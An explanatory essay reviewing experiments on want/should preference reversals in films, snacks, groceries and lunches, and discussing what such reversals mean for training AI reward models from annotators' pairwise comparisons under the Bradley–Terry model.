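# Choosing for later and choosing for now: should and want options, and what they mean for learning rewards from comparisons

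## What are should and want options, and how do AI systems learn from comparisons?

A want/should conflict is a choice between something a person would enjoy more now (the want option) and something that would do them more good later (the should option), such as an action film and a documentary, or chocolate and fruit. In decades of experiments by psychologists and economists, people have tended to take the should option when choosing for next week and the want option when choosing for tonight. This pattern matters for AI because developers train AI systems on people's choices between two answers, and the person choosing is often somebody who will never use either.

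For example, suppose a woman subscribes to a service that rents DVDs by post. She can keep three discs at home for as long as she likes, without late fees, and whenever she returns one, the company sends the next title on her list. One Sunday she puts a history documentary at the top of the list and an action film below it. When they arrive, she watches the action film on her first free evening and returns it. The documentary sits by the television for three weeks while she watches other discs that arrived later. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), a study of an Australian rental company's records, treats renting a film as a choice for the future and picking a disc off the shelf as a separate choice for the present.

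### Should and want as relative terms

The terms come from an article on organisational behaviour, *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, in which Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) described people in this kind of conflict as if they had two selves: an emotional, impulsive want self and a thoughtful, cool-headed should self. On their account, the want self tends to win at the moment of decision because it can override the should self, so a person does well to negotiate with it. They took a disagreement between the selves as a reason to look harder at both sides rather than always side with the should self, since a hunch may carry information that a person cannot put into words. In three later studies, reported in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, Lituchi, Bazerman and colleagues (2002) found that people's behaviour was closer to what the want self preferred,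 and that it was the want self whose preferences shifted over time.

Talk of two selves is vivid and hard to measure. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, moved the distinction from the person to the options, and defined it by utility, the economist's word for how much good something does a person. Two options form a want/should pair when both of these hold:

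- At the moment of consumption, the want option gives more utility than the should option.
- Over all later periods added together, with a small steady discount for delay, the should option gives more utility than the want option.

In an invented example, the documentary gives its viewer 3 units of enjoyment on the evening and 5 units of benefit afterwards, in what she knows and can talk about. The action film gives 6 on the evening and 1 afterwards. The action film is therefore the want option (6 against 3) and the documentary is the should option (5 against 1). The documentary is the better choice overall, by 8 to 7. If the documentary were less informative and gave her only 3 units afterwards, both films would keep their labels, since 3 is still more than 1, but the action film would be the better choice, by 7 to 6.

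The word "should" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests a verdict that the definition doesn't contain. Milkman and colleagues say explicitly, and Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues (2015) repeat in a later review, *Want-Should Conflict*, that the immediate pleasure is sometimes large enough to make the want option the rational one. Some people even indulge too little because they dislike feeling wasteful or irresponsible, though the reviewers judge overindulgence to be more common and usually more harmful. They also concede that a definition by utility leaves out craving, which is a large part of what wanting feels like.

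Whether something is a should or a want option also depends on the alternative. Frozen yoghurt is a should option compared with ice cream and a want option compared with an apple. Many pairs involve no conflict, because one option is both nicer now and better for later.

Other researchers call should options virtues, necessities, or utilitarian, cognitive or "affect-poor" goods, and want options vices, luxuries, or hedonic, affective or "affect-rich" goods. These terms are not quite synonyms, and Khan, Dhar and Wertenbroch (2004), in *A Behavioral Decision Theoretic Perspective on Hedonic and Utilitarian Choice*, sort them by research tradition. *Vice* and *virtue*, like want and should, are about timing: a relative vice is the option a person prefers when she considers only the immediate consequences and holds the delayed ones fixed. *Hedonic* and *utilitarian* are about purpose, and they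 are a matter of degree. The same mobile phone is utilitarian if someone buys it to call for help in an emergency and hedonic if she buys it to chat with friends. Neither purchase has to involve a tradeoff between now and later, so a finding about hedonic goods applies to want options only where the pleasure comes early and the benefit of the alternative comes late.

### Advance choices, immediate choices and reversals

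A person makes an advance choice when she decides now what she will consume later, and an immediate choice when she decides at the moment of consumption. A preference reversal occurs when she picks one option in an advance choice and then picks the other, from the same set, in an immediate choice.

The words "from the same set" matter. The woman with the DVDs might put off the documentary simply because something better came in the post. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) describe a field experiment designed to rule out this explanation. Customers of two groceries, one in Chicago and one in Los Angeles, each ordered a basket from a list of twenty foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. About a week later, a delivery person brought the basket and, without having warned the customer, offered to swap up to four items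 for others from the list. Customers could have ordered any of the resulting baskets the week before, so new options can't explain the swaps.

A customer may still make a swap simply because she learned something in the meantime. Perhaps the tomatoes arrived bruised, or her sister is coming to dinner and hates carrots. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) distinguished this ordinary change of mind from one that involves no new information. He imagined someone who makes a plan, remains free to reconsider it, and finds that everything has turned out as she expected, including what she can afford and what she desires. He concluded that she generally won't follow the plan, even though the only change is that the date is nearer. His example was champagne on 26 September. A person may value that glass because the 26th is his birthday,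 which matters as much to him in June as on the day itself. Or he may value it more merely because the date is closer, and that kind of shift can overturn a plan even when he has learned nothing new.

A single swap can't show which of these has happened, so researchers look at the direction of many swaps. Sadoff and colleagues argue that accidents and passing moods should push people both ways, so a steady shift from fruit to snacks needs another explanation. Bad surprises are harder to rule out because they can push people mainly one way. In Chicago, all the fruit and vegetables could spoil, but none of the snacks could. For Los Angeles, the team chose mostly perishable foods of both kinds, with most of the snacks coming from the bakery counter, so that a disappointing delivery could affect either kind.

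### From comparisons to scores

The same distinction can apply to a choice between two pieces of text. Suppose a student is stuck on a calculus problem and asks an AI tutor for help. The tutor could give her a guided hint, which points to the line where she went wrong and leaves the rest to her, or a full solution, which she can copy out. By the definition above, the full solution is the want option because it ends her frustration tonight, and the hint is the should option because it leaves her better at calculus when the exam comes. This classification is an assumption about this student. Someone who works through a full solution line by line may learn as much from it as from a hint, in which case the two options don't conflict. A student with ten minutes until a deadline, in a subject she will never need again, may be right to take the solution.

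She can choose in advance, by setting the tutor to "hints only" at the start of term, or on the spot, at eleven the night before a problem sheet is due. If she chooses hints at the start of term but takes the solution that night, and nothing about the course has surprised her in between, the switch is a preference reversal.

Developers often learn about such choices from somebody else. A language model, the kind of program behind such a tutor, can produce many different answers to the same request, so developers pay people, known as annotators, to compare them and find out which are good. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads the student's message and two possible answers and marks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record of this as the request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Annotators make these judgements under instructions and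 time pressure, and they may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong.

From a large pile of these records the developer fits a reward model. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Nobody supplies the right number for any answer. The developer has only the pairs, and needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The most common rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

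P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers and e is about 2.718. The expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the hint has a score of 2 and the full solution a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the hint about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 times in 100, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in scores from annotators' choices. If they picked the hint 73 times in 100, the difference must be the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is roughly 1.

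Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same predictions. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a request doesn't change the predicted choices, so a single score means little on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model in small steps to lower the average penalty over all the records. The penalty for each record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's actual choice. If the hint scores 2 and the solution scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a record in which the hint won and 1.31 for one in which the solution won. This method is logistic regression on differences in score, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the derivation.

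In the standard approach, summarised in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and correction, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If hints score above solutions, the tutor gradually gives more hints. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (2023), skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) explain in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that this method still learns a reward, which is implicit in the language model, so it has the same problem.

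### One score behind every choice

All of this assumes that one fixed scoring function underlies the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption formally: there exists a function r for which the formula holds for every request and every pair of answers. Sawarni and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward function is the same across all their samples, and note that this is common practice.

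Few people who work with the model take it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Some of its failures are well known. Preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also disagree, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that two-way comparisons alone cannot reveal what mixture of tastes produced them. In practice, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a developer who pools comparisons from many people gets a score that depends partly on how she sampled them, and she cannot claim to have found a neutral "human preference".

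Should/want reversals would cause difficulty even with a single annotator whose preferences were never circular. The student picks the hint if she sees her November message and both answers in September, but she picks the solution if she sees the same three texts at eleven at night in November. Her first choice requires r(hint) to be higher than r(solution), and her second requires the reverse. No r can fit both choices, because r depends only on the request and the answer, which are the same both times.

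The Bradley–Terry model allows some inconsistency. If the hint scores 1 higher than the solution, a person should still choose the solution about 27 times in 100. But the model treats those 27 choices as chance, unrelated to whether she is choosing for now or for later. If her choices for later lean towards the hint and her choices for now lean towards the solution, the inconsistency follows a pattern that a single difference between two scores can't represent.

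In principle, the developer could fix this by adding the time of use to the request, so that the reward model scores an answer for a student who needs it tonight separately from the same answer for a student planning her term. One fixed function could then account for both choices. Sometimes the request already contains a clue ("this is due tomorrow"), but the usual record doesn't include when the answer will be used or who will use it. The annotator has neither a problem sheet due in the morning nor an exam in June, so it is unclear which of the student's two choices the annotator's judgement resembles.

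Researchers have measured these reversals with things like money, food and films. How much this matters for AI depends on whether people also reverse their preferences between AI answers, which is an inference from those results. The inference seems fairly safe for the tutor, since copying out a solution the night before a deadline is a lot like eating the chocolate. It seems much weaker for someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia, because she would prefer the right answer to a wrong one whether she gets it now or in a week.

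## What happened when people chose films and snacks for later and then for now?

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had some participants choose a series of films all at once (simultaneous choice), so they would see many of them only after a delay. Others chose one film at a time (sequential choice). Read and colleagues predicted that people choosing all at once would pick more highbrow films, because people prefer should options when the options are some way off. They also predicted that this group would mix highbrow and lowbrow films more, because people tend to vary their picks when they choose several things together. Both predictions held for films and, in a second experiment, for lottery tickets, where the want option was an instant-win ticket and the should option was a ticket for a prize draw.

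*Applications of Present Bias*, a set of economics lecture slides (Bushong, 2022), gives the shares of people who chose lowbrow and highbrow films at each delay. The 24 films included *Four Weddings and a Funeral* (lowbrow) and *Schindler's List* (highbrow). When people picked a film for that night, 66% took a lowbrow one. The share was 37% for a film a week away and 29% for one two weeks away. Highbrow films therefore rose from about a third of the choices to more than two thirds, and most of that change came within the first week.

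*More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004), a blog post about DVDs that subscribers order and never watch, includes an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who doubted that films are a fair case. Stilwell recognised his own behaviour in the experiment, but he objected that the two kinds of film hardly differ in the harm they do the viewer, apart perhaps from some wasted time. His objection is a problem for the definition from Read and colleagues, in which a vice gives a small immediate reward and does a large delayed harm. It matters less under the definition from Milkman and colleagues, which requires only that the highbrow film do its viewer more good afterwards.

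The labels are also rough. A former subscriber who commented on Farrell's post had rented *Before Sunrise* and *Lost in Translation* with his wife. They watched *Before Sunrise* first, and he called it their "vice" because they had already seen it, which made it the easy choice. Sorting films by title would miss this. Such mistakes probably blur the difference between choices for tonight and choices for next week, though, and it is hard to see how they could create it.

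### The wish for variety

Someone who picks several films at once may include a highbrow one just because she wants variety. If most people's favourites are lowbrow, any wish for variety will add highbrow films to their picks. So the fact that people who chose all their films at once picked more highbrow ones doesn't by itself show that delay made the difference.

The wish for variety can be strong. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson in which people chose three snacks to eat on three different days. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks. When they chose one on each day, only 9% did.

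Read and Loewenstein tested three sensible reasons for this gap. People might be unsure what they like and want to spread the risk, so the researchers let some participants taste every snack before choosing. People might also want to learn about unfamiliar snacks, so others got samples of everything straight after they chose. Finally, people who choose one snack at a time might want variety but forget what they have had, so the researchers reminded some of them of their earlier choices. The results supported none of these explanations. Read and Loewenstein concluded that people mentally shrink the time between snacks, so that three chocolate bars on three separate days seem like three in a row, and that they treat picks presented together as a package to balance. In a study they cite, Kahneman and Snell had people eat yoghurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven consecutive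 days. The participants predicted that they would like both much less by the end, but they liked the yoghurt more on the last day than on the first.

Variety can explain why people choose a highbrow film at all, but not so easily why they schedule it for later. Suppose everyone picked films for all three dates at once and simply alternated between the two kinds. If 66% took a lowbrow film for tonight, 34% would take one for next week and 66% for the week after. The actual share for next week was 37%, close to what alternation predicts, so it is weak evidence for an effect of delay. The share for two weeks away is much better evidence, because it was 29% where alternation predicts 66%. To get 29% from variety alone, people would have to switch once and then keep choosing the same kind, which is possible but seems an odd way to seek variety.

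### Fruit or chocolate in Amsterdam

A simpler way to deal with the problem is to give each person only one thing to choose. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) did this with snacks at work in *Predicting Hunger*. Their 200 participants worked in Amsterdam for banks, insurance companies, a hospital, the university and several shops. The researchers didn't tell them this was an experiment. They said they were giving away free snacks and would come back in a week with the one each person chose.

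The options were apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers bars, paprika-flavoured crisps and borrelnoten, a Dutch nut snack. A separate group of 18 people had ranked apples and bananas as the healthiest of these. Each employee chose a snack to receive at a stated time a week later. At that time the researchers returned and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked which snack the person wanted right away.

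Read and van Leeuwen also varied how hungry people were. They scheduled each of the two visits either straight after lunch, when most people would be satisfied, or in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. This gave four groups of 50. The table shows what each group chose. The shares for immediate choices are calculated from the advance choices and the rates of switching.

| State at advance choice | State at immediate choice | Chose fruit in advance | Chose fruit on the spot | Gave up fruit, of those who had chosen it | Changed to fruit, of those who had not |
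|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 8% | 82% | 5% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 44% | 12% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 56% | 18% | 69% | 0% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 74% | 30% | 62% | 8% |

Across all four groups, 99 of the 200 employees chose fruit in advance and 34 chose it on the spot. (The printed counts seem to be off by one person in two of the groups, but the errors cancel.) Of the 99 who had chosen fruit, 70 switched to something else, while 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

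The 74% figure describes only the people who had just had lunch and were choosing for just after lunch. Among those who were hungry and would be hungry again, 22% planned to have fruit. A majority chose fruit for next week in two of the four groups. In all four, the share choosing fruit fell between the advance choice and the immediate one.

The menu could have caused a little of this fall, because four of the six snacks were unhealthy. If some people had forgotten their first choice and chosen again at random, they would have got fruit one time in three. People who had first chosen fruit would then have switched to an unhealthy snack about twice as often as the others switched to fruit. In fact they switched about fourteen times as often (71% against 5%).

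### Why hunger isn't the whole explanation

Read and van Leeuwen varied hunger because earlier work by Loewenstein and others suggested that people are bad at imagining themselves in a different bodily or emotional state. Loewenstein called this failure an empathy gap. In one experiment from that work, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before attempting the quiz took the chocolate far more often than those who chose afterwards. The first group had apparently underestimated how curious the quiz would make them.

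The advance choices in Amsterdam showed the same kind of gap. Among people who would get their snack just after lunch, 44% of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who chose while satisfied. People partly accounted for their future hunger. Among those who had just eaten, 56% picked something unhealthy for a late-afternoon snack, compared with 26% for one after lunch.

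Misjudged hunger may well explain reversals in the group that went from satisfied to hungry. An employee who has just had lunch might order an apple for five o'clock, then take a Mars bar because she is hungrier than she expected. But misjudged hunger doesn't explain the reversals well among people who were satisfied both times, since they could predict next week's appetite from how they felt when they ordered. Of these 50 people, 37 chose fruit in advance. A week later, 23 of those 37 gave it up, while one person changed to fruit.

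Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such a smoker knows how strong the craving is, because she feels it as she makes the promise, but she is willing to ask her future self for restraint that she won't show now. On this reading, the employees knew what they would want and chose fruit anyway.

The people who were hungry both times also tended to switch away from fruit, but the evidence is weaker because only 11 of them chose fruit at first. Nine of those 11 gave it up, and two others switched to fruit. The difference is statistically significant by Read and van Leeuwen's own test, but a plain sign test on nine against two gives a probability of about 0.07, so this group's result would not be convincing by itself.

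The group that went from hungry to satisfied may be the most informative. If people's only mistake were misjudging their later hunger, this group should have ordered too much chocolate and then preferred an apple after lunch. But no one who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched to fruit, and 69% of those who had ordered fruit took something unhealthy, even though they were now less hungry.

Other things besides hunger vary from day to day, and Bushong raises uncertainty about future tastes as a possible confound. Suppose that a woman is tired on 6 evenings in 10, when the action film is better for her by 1 unit, counting all later benefits. On the other 4 she is alert, and the documentary is better by 3. When she chooses for tonight, she knows how she feels, so she picks the action film 6 times in 10. When she chooses for an evening two weeks away, she doesn't know how she will feel, and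 the documentary is better on average because 4 × 3 is more than 6 × 1. She will therefore always choose documentaries for later and usually choose action films for tonight, even though she gives the present no extra weight.

The same reasoning could apply to snacks, and it would produce lopsided switching of the kind in the table. Passing moods push people both ways equally only if the average of all moods favours neither option. This leaves a gap in Sadoff and colleagues' argument about groceries, that such moods should push people both ways. Uncertainty could explain some of the large fall in Amsterdam, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, since that would require the great majority of employees to be in the less important mood when the researchers came back.

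### A larger Dutch study with smaller reversals

*Discrepancy between snack choice intentions and behavior* (Weijzen, de Graaf and Dijksterhuis, 2008) reports a similar test with 585 Dutch office employees in their workplace cafeterias. Each participant marked on paper which of two healthy and two unhealthy snacks they would choose, and a week later picked one from the same four.

Of the 285 people who intended to have a healthy snack, 78 (27%) took an unhealthy one. Of the 300 who intended to have an unhealthy snack, 24 (8%) took a healthy one. With two snacks of each kind, people re-picking at random would switch at the same rate in both directions, so the difference between 27% and 8% again suggests a lean towards the want option. This lean is much smaller than in the earlier Amsterdam study. The number of people choosing healthy snacks fell from 285 to 231, a drop of about 9 percentage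 points, compared with more than 30 in Amsterdam.

It isn't clear why the two results differ so much, since the procedures were alike. The doctoral thesis containing the full study, *Dynamics of Food Choice and Sensory Specific Satiety* (Weijzen, 2008), gives one clue. The healthy snacks were an apple and a banana, and the unhealthy ones were a Snickers bar and a molasses waffle. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated the fruit 6.8 out of 9 for pleasantness on average, and the unhealthy snacks 6.2. More than half of them ate apples or bananas every week, but only 8% ate the unhealthy snacks that often. Many of these people may have felt no conflict, because they found the fruit more pleasant and it was also healthier.

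The 78 people who gave up their healthy choice took the unhealthy snack, even though on average they rated the fruit higher (7.2) than the unhealthy snacks (6.1). By definition a want option gives more pleasure at the time, so either these people weren't choosing a want option or the ratings didn't measure that pleasure accurately. The ratings could easily have been inaccurate, because each was an average over two snacks. A person who loves Snickers and dislikes waffles would seem lukewarm about both. Participants also gave the ratings in an online questionnaire up to a week after the choice, so they were imagining the snacks, much as someone choosing for later does. But some of these switches may not have been should/want reversals. Weijzen suggests that people might have treated a free snack as a treat, or wanted a change after a week.

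Many people also dropped out. Of the 1,064 employees who made the first choice, 621 made the second, and 585 of those completed the questionnaire. Among the 443 who didn't make the second choice, 47% had intended to have a healthy snack, close to the 49% among those who completed the study. So the people who stayed had similar intentions to those who left, though they may have been better or worse at sticking to them. Read and van Leeuwen lost fewer people. They recruited 60 for each group to be sure of 50, and failed to find only 14 of those they had promised a snack.

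The studies had conflicting results about who reverses. In Amsterdam, women chose slightly fewer unhealthy snacks than men in advance and significantly more on the spot. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this from a survey in which more women than men regarded sweet foods as pleasant but unhealthy, which would make the conflict sharper for them. In the cafeteria study, people who kept to a healthy choice did not differ from those who gave it up in sex, dietary restraint or attitudes to health. *Predictors of the consistency between healthy snack choice intentions and actual behaviour* (Weijzen, de Graaf and Dijksterhuis, 2009), a further study of 538 people, found that women were more likely than men to keep to a healthy intention, as were people with more education, stronger self-control or a habit of healthy snacking. The differences between men and women may depend on the snacks and the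 workplace, or one of the results may be due to chance.

### How the first choice can affect the second

When Read and van Leeuwen came back with the snacks, many employees felt that they ought to take what they had originally chosen. The researchers told them that they could have anything and there was plenty of each kind. Some employees asked whether the researchers knew what they had picked the week before, which suggests that they found it awkward to change their minds in front of a stranger. The researchers said no and showed them a list with only names on it.

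If people felt this pressure, the study understates how often they would have preferred something else. Read and van Leeuwen noticed a related pattern among groups that were equally hungry at the second visit. More people ate fruit in the group where more had planned to: 6 against 4 in the two hungry groups, and 15 against 9 in the two satisfied ones. If only present hunger had mattered, the groups in each pair would have made similar choices. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people anchored on their earlier choice, and that planning to eat a salad is still worthwhile even if you will probably order the hamburger. The advice may be sound, but differences of two and six people are small enough to be chance, and the researchers present the analysis as an afterthought that needs further work.

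The 2009 study by Weijzen and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Participants chose on paper from eight snacks, four healthy and four unhealthy, and the next day chose from eight different ones, so nobody could repeat her first answer. Of those who had intended to have a healthy snack, 24% took an unhealthy one, close to the 27% in the cafeteria study, even though the delay was a day instead of a week. But because the snacks had changed, these switches don't meet the definition of a preference reversal, which requires both choices to come from the same set. Someone might want melon but none of the healthy snacks offered the next day.

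A researcher could avoid anchoring altogether by asking one group to choose for next week and a different group to choose for now, but she would then never see anyone change their mind. With separate groups, the Amsterdam study would have shown that about 50% chose fruit in advance and 17% on the spot, but not that 75 people switched, 70 of them in the same direction. Comparing totals can also hide reversals, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

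Much of the wider research on intentions and behaviour has a different weakness. Inauen (2016) points out that the theory is about what happens within one person, but most of the evidence comes from differences between people. Suppose one man intends to eat fruit five times this week and eats it three times, while another intends to eat it three times and eats it once. Across the two men, intention predicts behaviour perfectly, yet both ate fruit two fewer times than they intended. The studies that Weijzen reviews, in which intentions explain between 18% and 39% of the variation in what people eat, therefore don't show how often people abandon their intentions. The snack experiments are better evidence on this because the same people made both choices.

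All of these experiments count switches, so they don't measure how strongly anyone preferred either option. A woman who slightly favours the apple on Monday and slightly favours the Mars bar a week later adds as much to the total as one who switches after resolving to give up chocolate. Bushong similarly notes that these data show that choices shift, but that it is hard to use them to estimate present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now.

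The stakes were also tiny. The snacks were free, so people lost no money by changing their minds, and one chocolate bar has almost no effect on anyone's health. People might behave differently if they had to pay for the food or faced the same choice every day.

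## Does the pattern appear in ordinary purchases, and how large is it?

In the snack experiments, the food was free and the researchers chose the menu. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, spent their own money and made their own lists. Milkman and colleagues analysed the company's records from March to June 2006, which cover 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers. All of them paid a flat monthly fee, and they kept each disc for an average of 12 days.

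The company knew when customers returned discs but not when they watched them, so the researchers assumed that the first disc returned was the first one watched. If people put off watching should films, they would keep them longer than want films. They would also be more likely to return two films rented in a row out of order if they had rented the should film first.

### How the researchers scored the films

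To test these predictions, Milkman and colleagues needed to place every film in the company's database on a scale from should to want. They used ratings from 145 American volunteers, who each scored 60 films from 1 to 7, once as want films and once as should films. A film's overall score was its average should rating minus its average want rating.

Only 500 of the rated films were among the 17,258 in the Quickflix database. The researchers used a regression to predict scores for the other films in the database from facts such as genre, age and censor's classification. Being a documentary added about 1.9 points to a film's score and being a drama added half a point, while horror and anime each took off about a point. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about the fighting in Papua New Guinea, was at the should end of the scale, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent 1991 science-fiction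 horror film, was at the want end.

The volunteers could earn a bonus if their ratings were close to everyone else's, which rewards guessing the consensus. But five research assistants on a flat fee produced similar scores, and using those scores made little difference to the main results. A bigger problem is that the regression explained only 44% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings, so two dramas of the same age and classification get almost the same score, however different they are. The scores are also the same for every customer, even though a film that one person watches out of duty can be another's favourite. Such random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

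### What happened to the discs

Customers kept should films only slightly longer. For each standard deviation towards the should end of the scale, the same customer kept a film 2% longer, which is about six hours on an average rental. The gap is larger between films near opposite ends of the scale. The model predicts that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

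To test for reversals, the researchers found 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other, with the second sent out before the first had come back. The customer had always ranked the first film higher on her list, but she returned the second film first in about 12% of pairs. The rate was 13.3% when the first film was the more should-like of the two and 11.3% when it was the more want-like. After the researchers compared each customer with herself and allowed for the films' lengths, the difference fell to 1.3 percentage points, which is about twice its standard error and could be due to chance. The result was clearer when they used the size of the gap between the two films' scores. Each standard deviation of that gap added 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a reversal, with a standard error of 0.3.

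Most reversals evidently had nothing to do with should and want. If the rate had been 11.3% for all pairs, there would have been about 120 fewer reversals out of 1,478. Among the 3,915 customers who had rented enough films for a separate estimate, 55% tended to keep should films longer and 45% tended to keep want films longer. These customers had about 26 rentals each, so many could have been misclassified by chance, and the true share who keep should films longer may be higher than 55%.

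The results by genre don't quite fit the theory. Documentaries had by far the highest should scores, but with other features held fixed, customers kept them only about 1% longer, which is not distinguishable from zero. They kept foreign films about 5% longer. Perhaps people put off reading subtitles after work more than they put off learning.

### Liking, moods and experience

Milkman and colleagues checked whether people might keep should films longer because they like them more, and so watch them twice or lend them to friends. Films with high should scores were slightly less popular. Controlling for popularity barely changed the results, and the effect on holding time was over 30% larger among the 200 most popular films. But popularity is a poor measure of liking, since the few people who rent an unpopular film may like it a lot. Subscribers' own ratings are better evidence, and they did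 not predict how long people kept a film once its genre and other features were accounted for.

People may also keep a should film until they are in the right mood, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A woman who is rarely in the mood for a war documentary may still be very glad to have one in the house when she is. Keeping the disc for three weeks would then be sensible, and she would have no reason to regret it.

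The researchers argued that if this were the reason, experience shouldn't change it, whereas people who were procrastinating might learn to stop. They measured experience by the number of discs a customer had rented since the start of 2006. Customers with average experience held a film 2.1% longer if it was one standard deviation higher on the should scale. For customers whose experience was one standard deviation above average, the difference was only 1.3%. The decline was steeper among the newest customers, as expected if people learn most at the beginning. Experienced customers didn't seem to be avoiding should films. If anything, they rented slightly more of them.

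This is suggestive, but there are three reasons to doubt it:

- People who rent a lot may differ from people who rent a little, whatever either group has learned. To deal with this, the researchers also looked for the decline within individual customers, and found it in 51.4% of 1,900 people. They call this statistically significant, but by an ordinary calculation chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.
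- In the analysis of reversals, the effect of experience was in the expected direction but was not significant.
- Someone who keeps films for the right mood can learn too. After a few months she may have a better idea of how often that mood comes, and stop holding on to documentaries for so long.

Milkman and colleagues also surveyed people who had rented DVDs. If someone had ever rented a should film before a want film but returned the want film first, the researchers asked why. Of 121 people, 64.5% said the want film was more appealing at the time, 31.4% said they were saving the should film for when they were in the mood, and 4.1% said they liked the should film so much that they held on to it. So people probably weren't keeping should films longer because they liked them more. But the most common answer doesn't settle whether they were procrastinating, because someone who was right to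 skip the should film that evening would give the same answer.

The rental records show a small tendency in the predicted direction. Present bias could explain it, but so could moods, at least in part.

### Groceries for tomorrow and for next week

In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, the same researchers (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010) studied a much larger set of purchases, using over a million orders that customers of a North American online grocer placed in 2005. Customers chose their delivery date, and the study covers orders finalised one to five days before delivery. Volunteers rated the grocer's 117 categories of goods as shoulds and wants, much as others had rated the films. Their scores agreed reasonably well with a panel of nutrition experts' views on which foods were healthy.

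When the same customer ordered between two and five days ahead, her basket was slightly healthier for each extra day. The share of her spending that went on fresh food rose by 0.24 percentage points a day, or 37 cents on an average order of $155, while the share that went on treats fell by 0.04 points, or 7 cents. For the same order total, she would therefore spend about a dollar more on fresh food if she ordered five days ahead instead of two. She also spent roughly 2% less overall for each extra day, perhaps because she was less sure what she would need.

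The pattern did not appear between orders placed one day ahead and two days ahead. Orders for the next day contained, if anything, slightly more should goods than orders for the day after, although the difference was never significant. This matters because most customers ordered for the next day. Milkman and colleagues suspected that people ordering for tomorrow have particular meals in mind, while people ordering for later are stocking up. They asked 230 people to imagine placing orders different numbers of days ahead, and the answers fitted this idea, but they came up with the explanation after seeing a result they hadn't predicted.

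They also say they can't tell from their data whether the delay caused the healthier baskets. A shopper may plan ahead in the same weeks that she cooks. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* (VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein, 2016), a later paper on lunches, adds that a person with a full pantry can wait longer for a delivery. She may also need little except fresh food, which would produce the same pattern without any conflict between should and want.

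### Lunches at work and at university

Researchers can tell whether delay itself makes a difference only if someone other than the customer decides when she orders. VanEpps and colleagues did this in two of their three studies.

Their first study did not assign people a time to order. It used 1,389 lunch orders by 394 employees of Humana, an American health-care company, who could order online at any time from seven in the morning. Lunches averaged 551 calories, and each extra hour between ordering and collection was associated with 31 to 38 fewer calories, depending on what else the analysis took into account. The relationship also held when the researchers compared the same person's orders on different days. But a decision to eat less might have led some people to order early, so that they couldn't change their minds later.

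In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned employees of the same company to order either before 10 a.m. or between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. After two weeks, each person switched to the other schedule for two more weeks. The 296 participants ordered lunches averaging 568 calories when they had to order early and 598 when they had to order late. This difference of about 5% narrowly misses the usual standard for significance, with p-values between 0.065 and 0.086 in the main analyses. The main course had fewer than 500 calories in 60% of the early orders and 53% of the late ones.

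Even this may slightly overstate the evidence. VanEpps and colleagues found no significant effect in their first wave of participants. They then recruited a second wave, labelled the low-calorie meals for that group, and pooled the data from both. Adding participants after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely, although labelling the meals was a reasonable change to try.

The kitchen also needed half an hour to prepare any order, so the late group was choosing for soon rather than for now. The third study removed this wait. The researchers offered 195 students a free lunch and randomly assigned them to choose it either before a morning class or straight after, when the food was ready. Those who chose before class ordered 890 calories on average, compared with 999 for those who chose afterwards. Both groups chose similar sandwiches, and most of the difference came from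 drinks and from the choice between fruit and a cookie.

The students who ordered early didn't seem to make up the calories later. Both groups left about a quarter of their food, and 44% of the early group planned an afternoon snack, compared with 65% of the other group. The early group was also less hungry when ordering. The researchers estimated that hunger accounted for about 25 calories of the roughly 100-calorie difference, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

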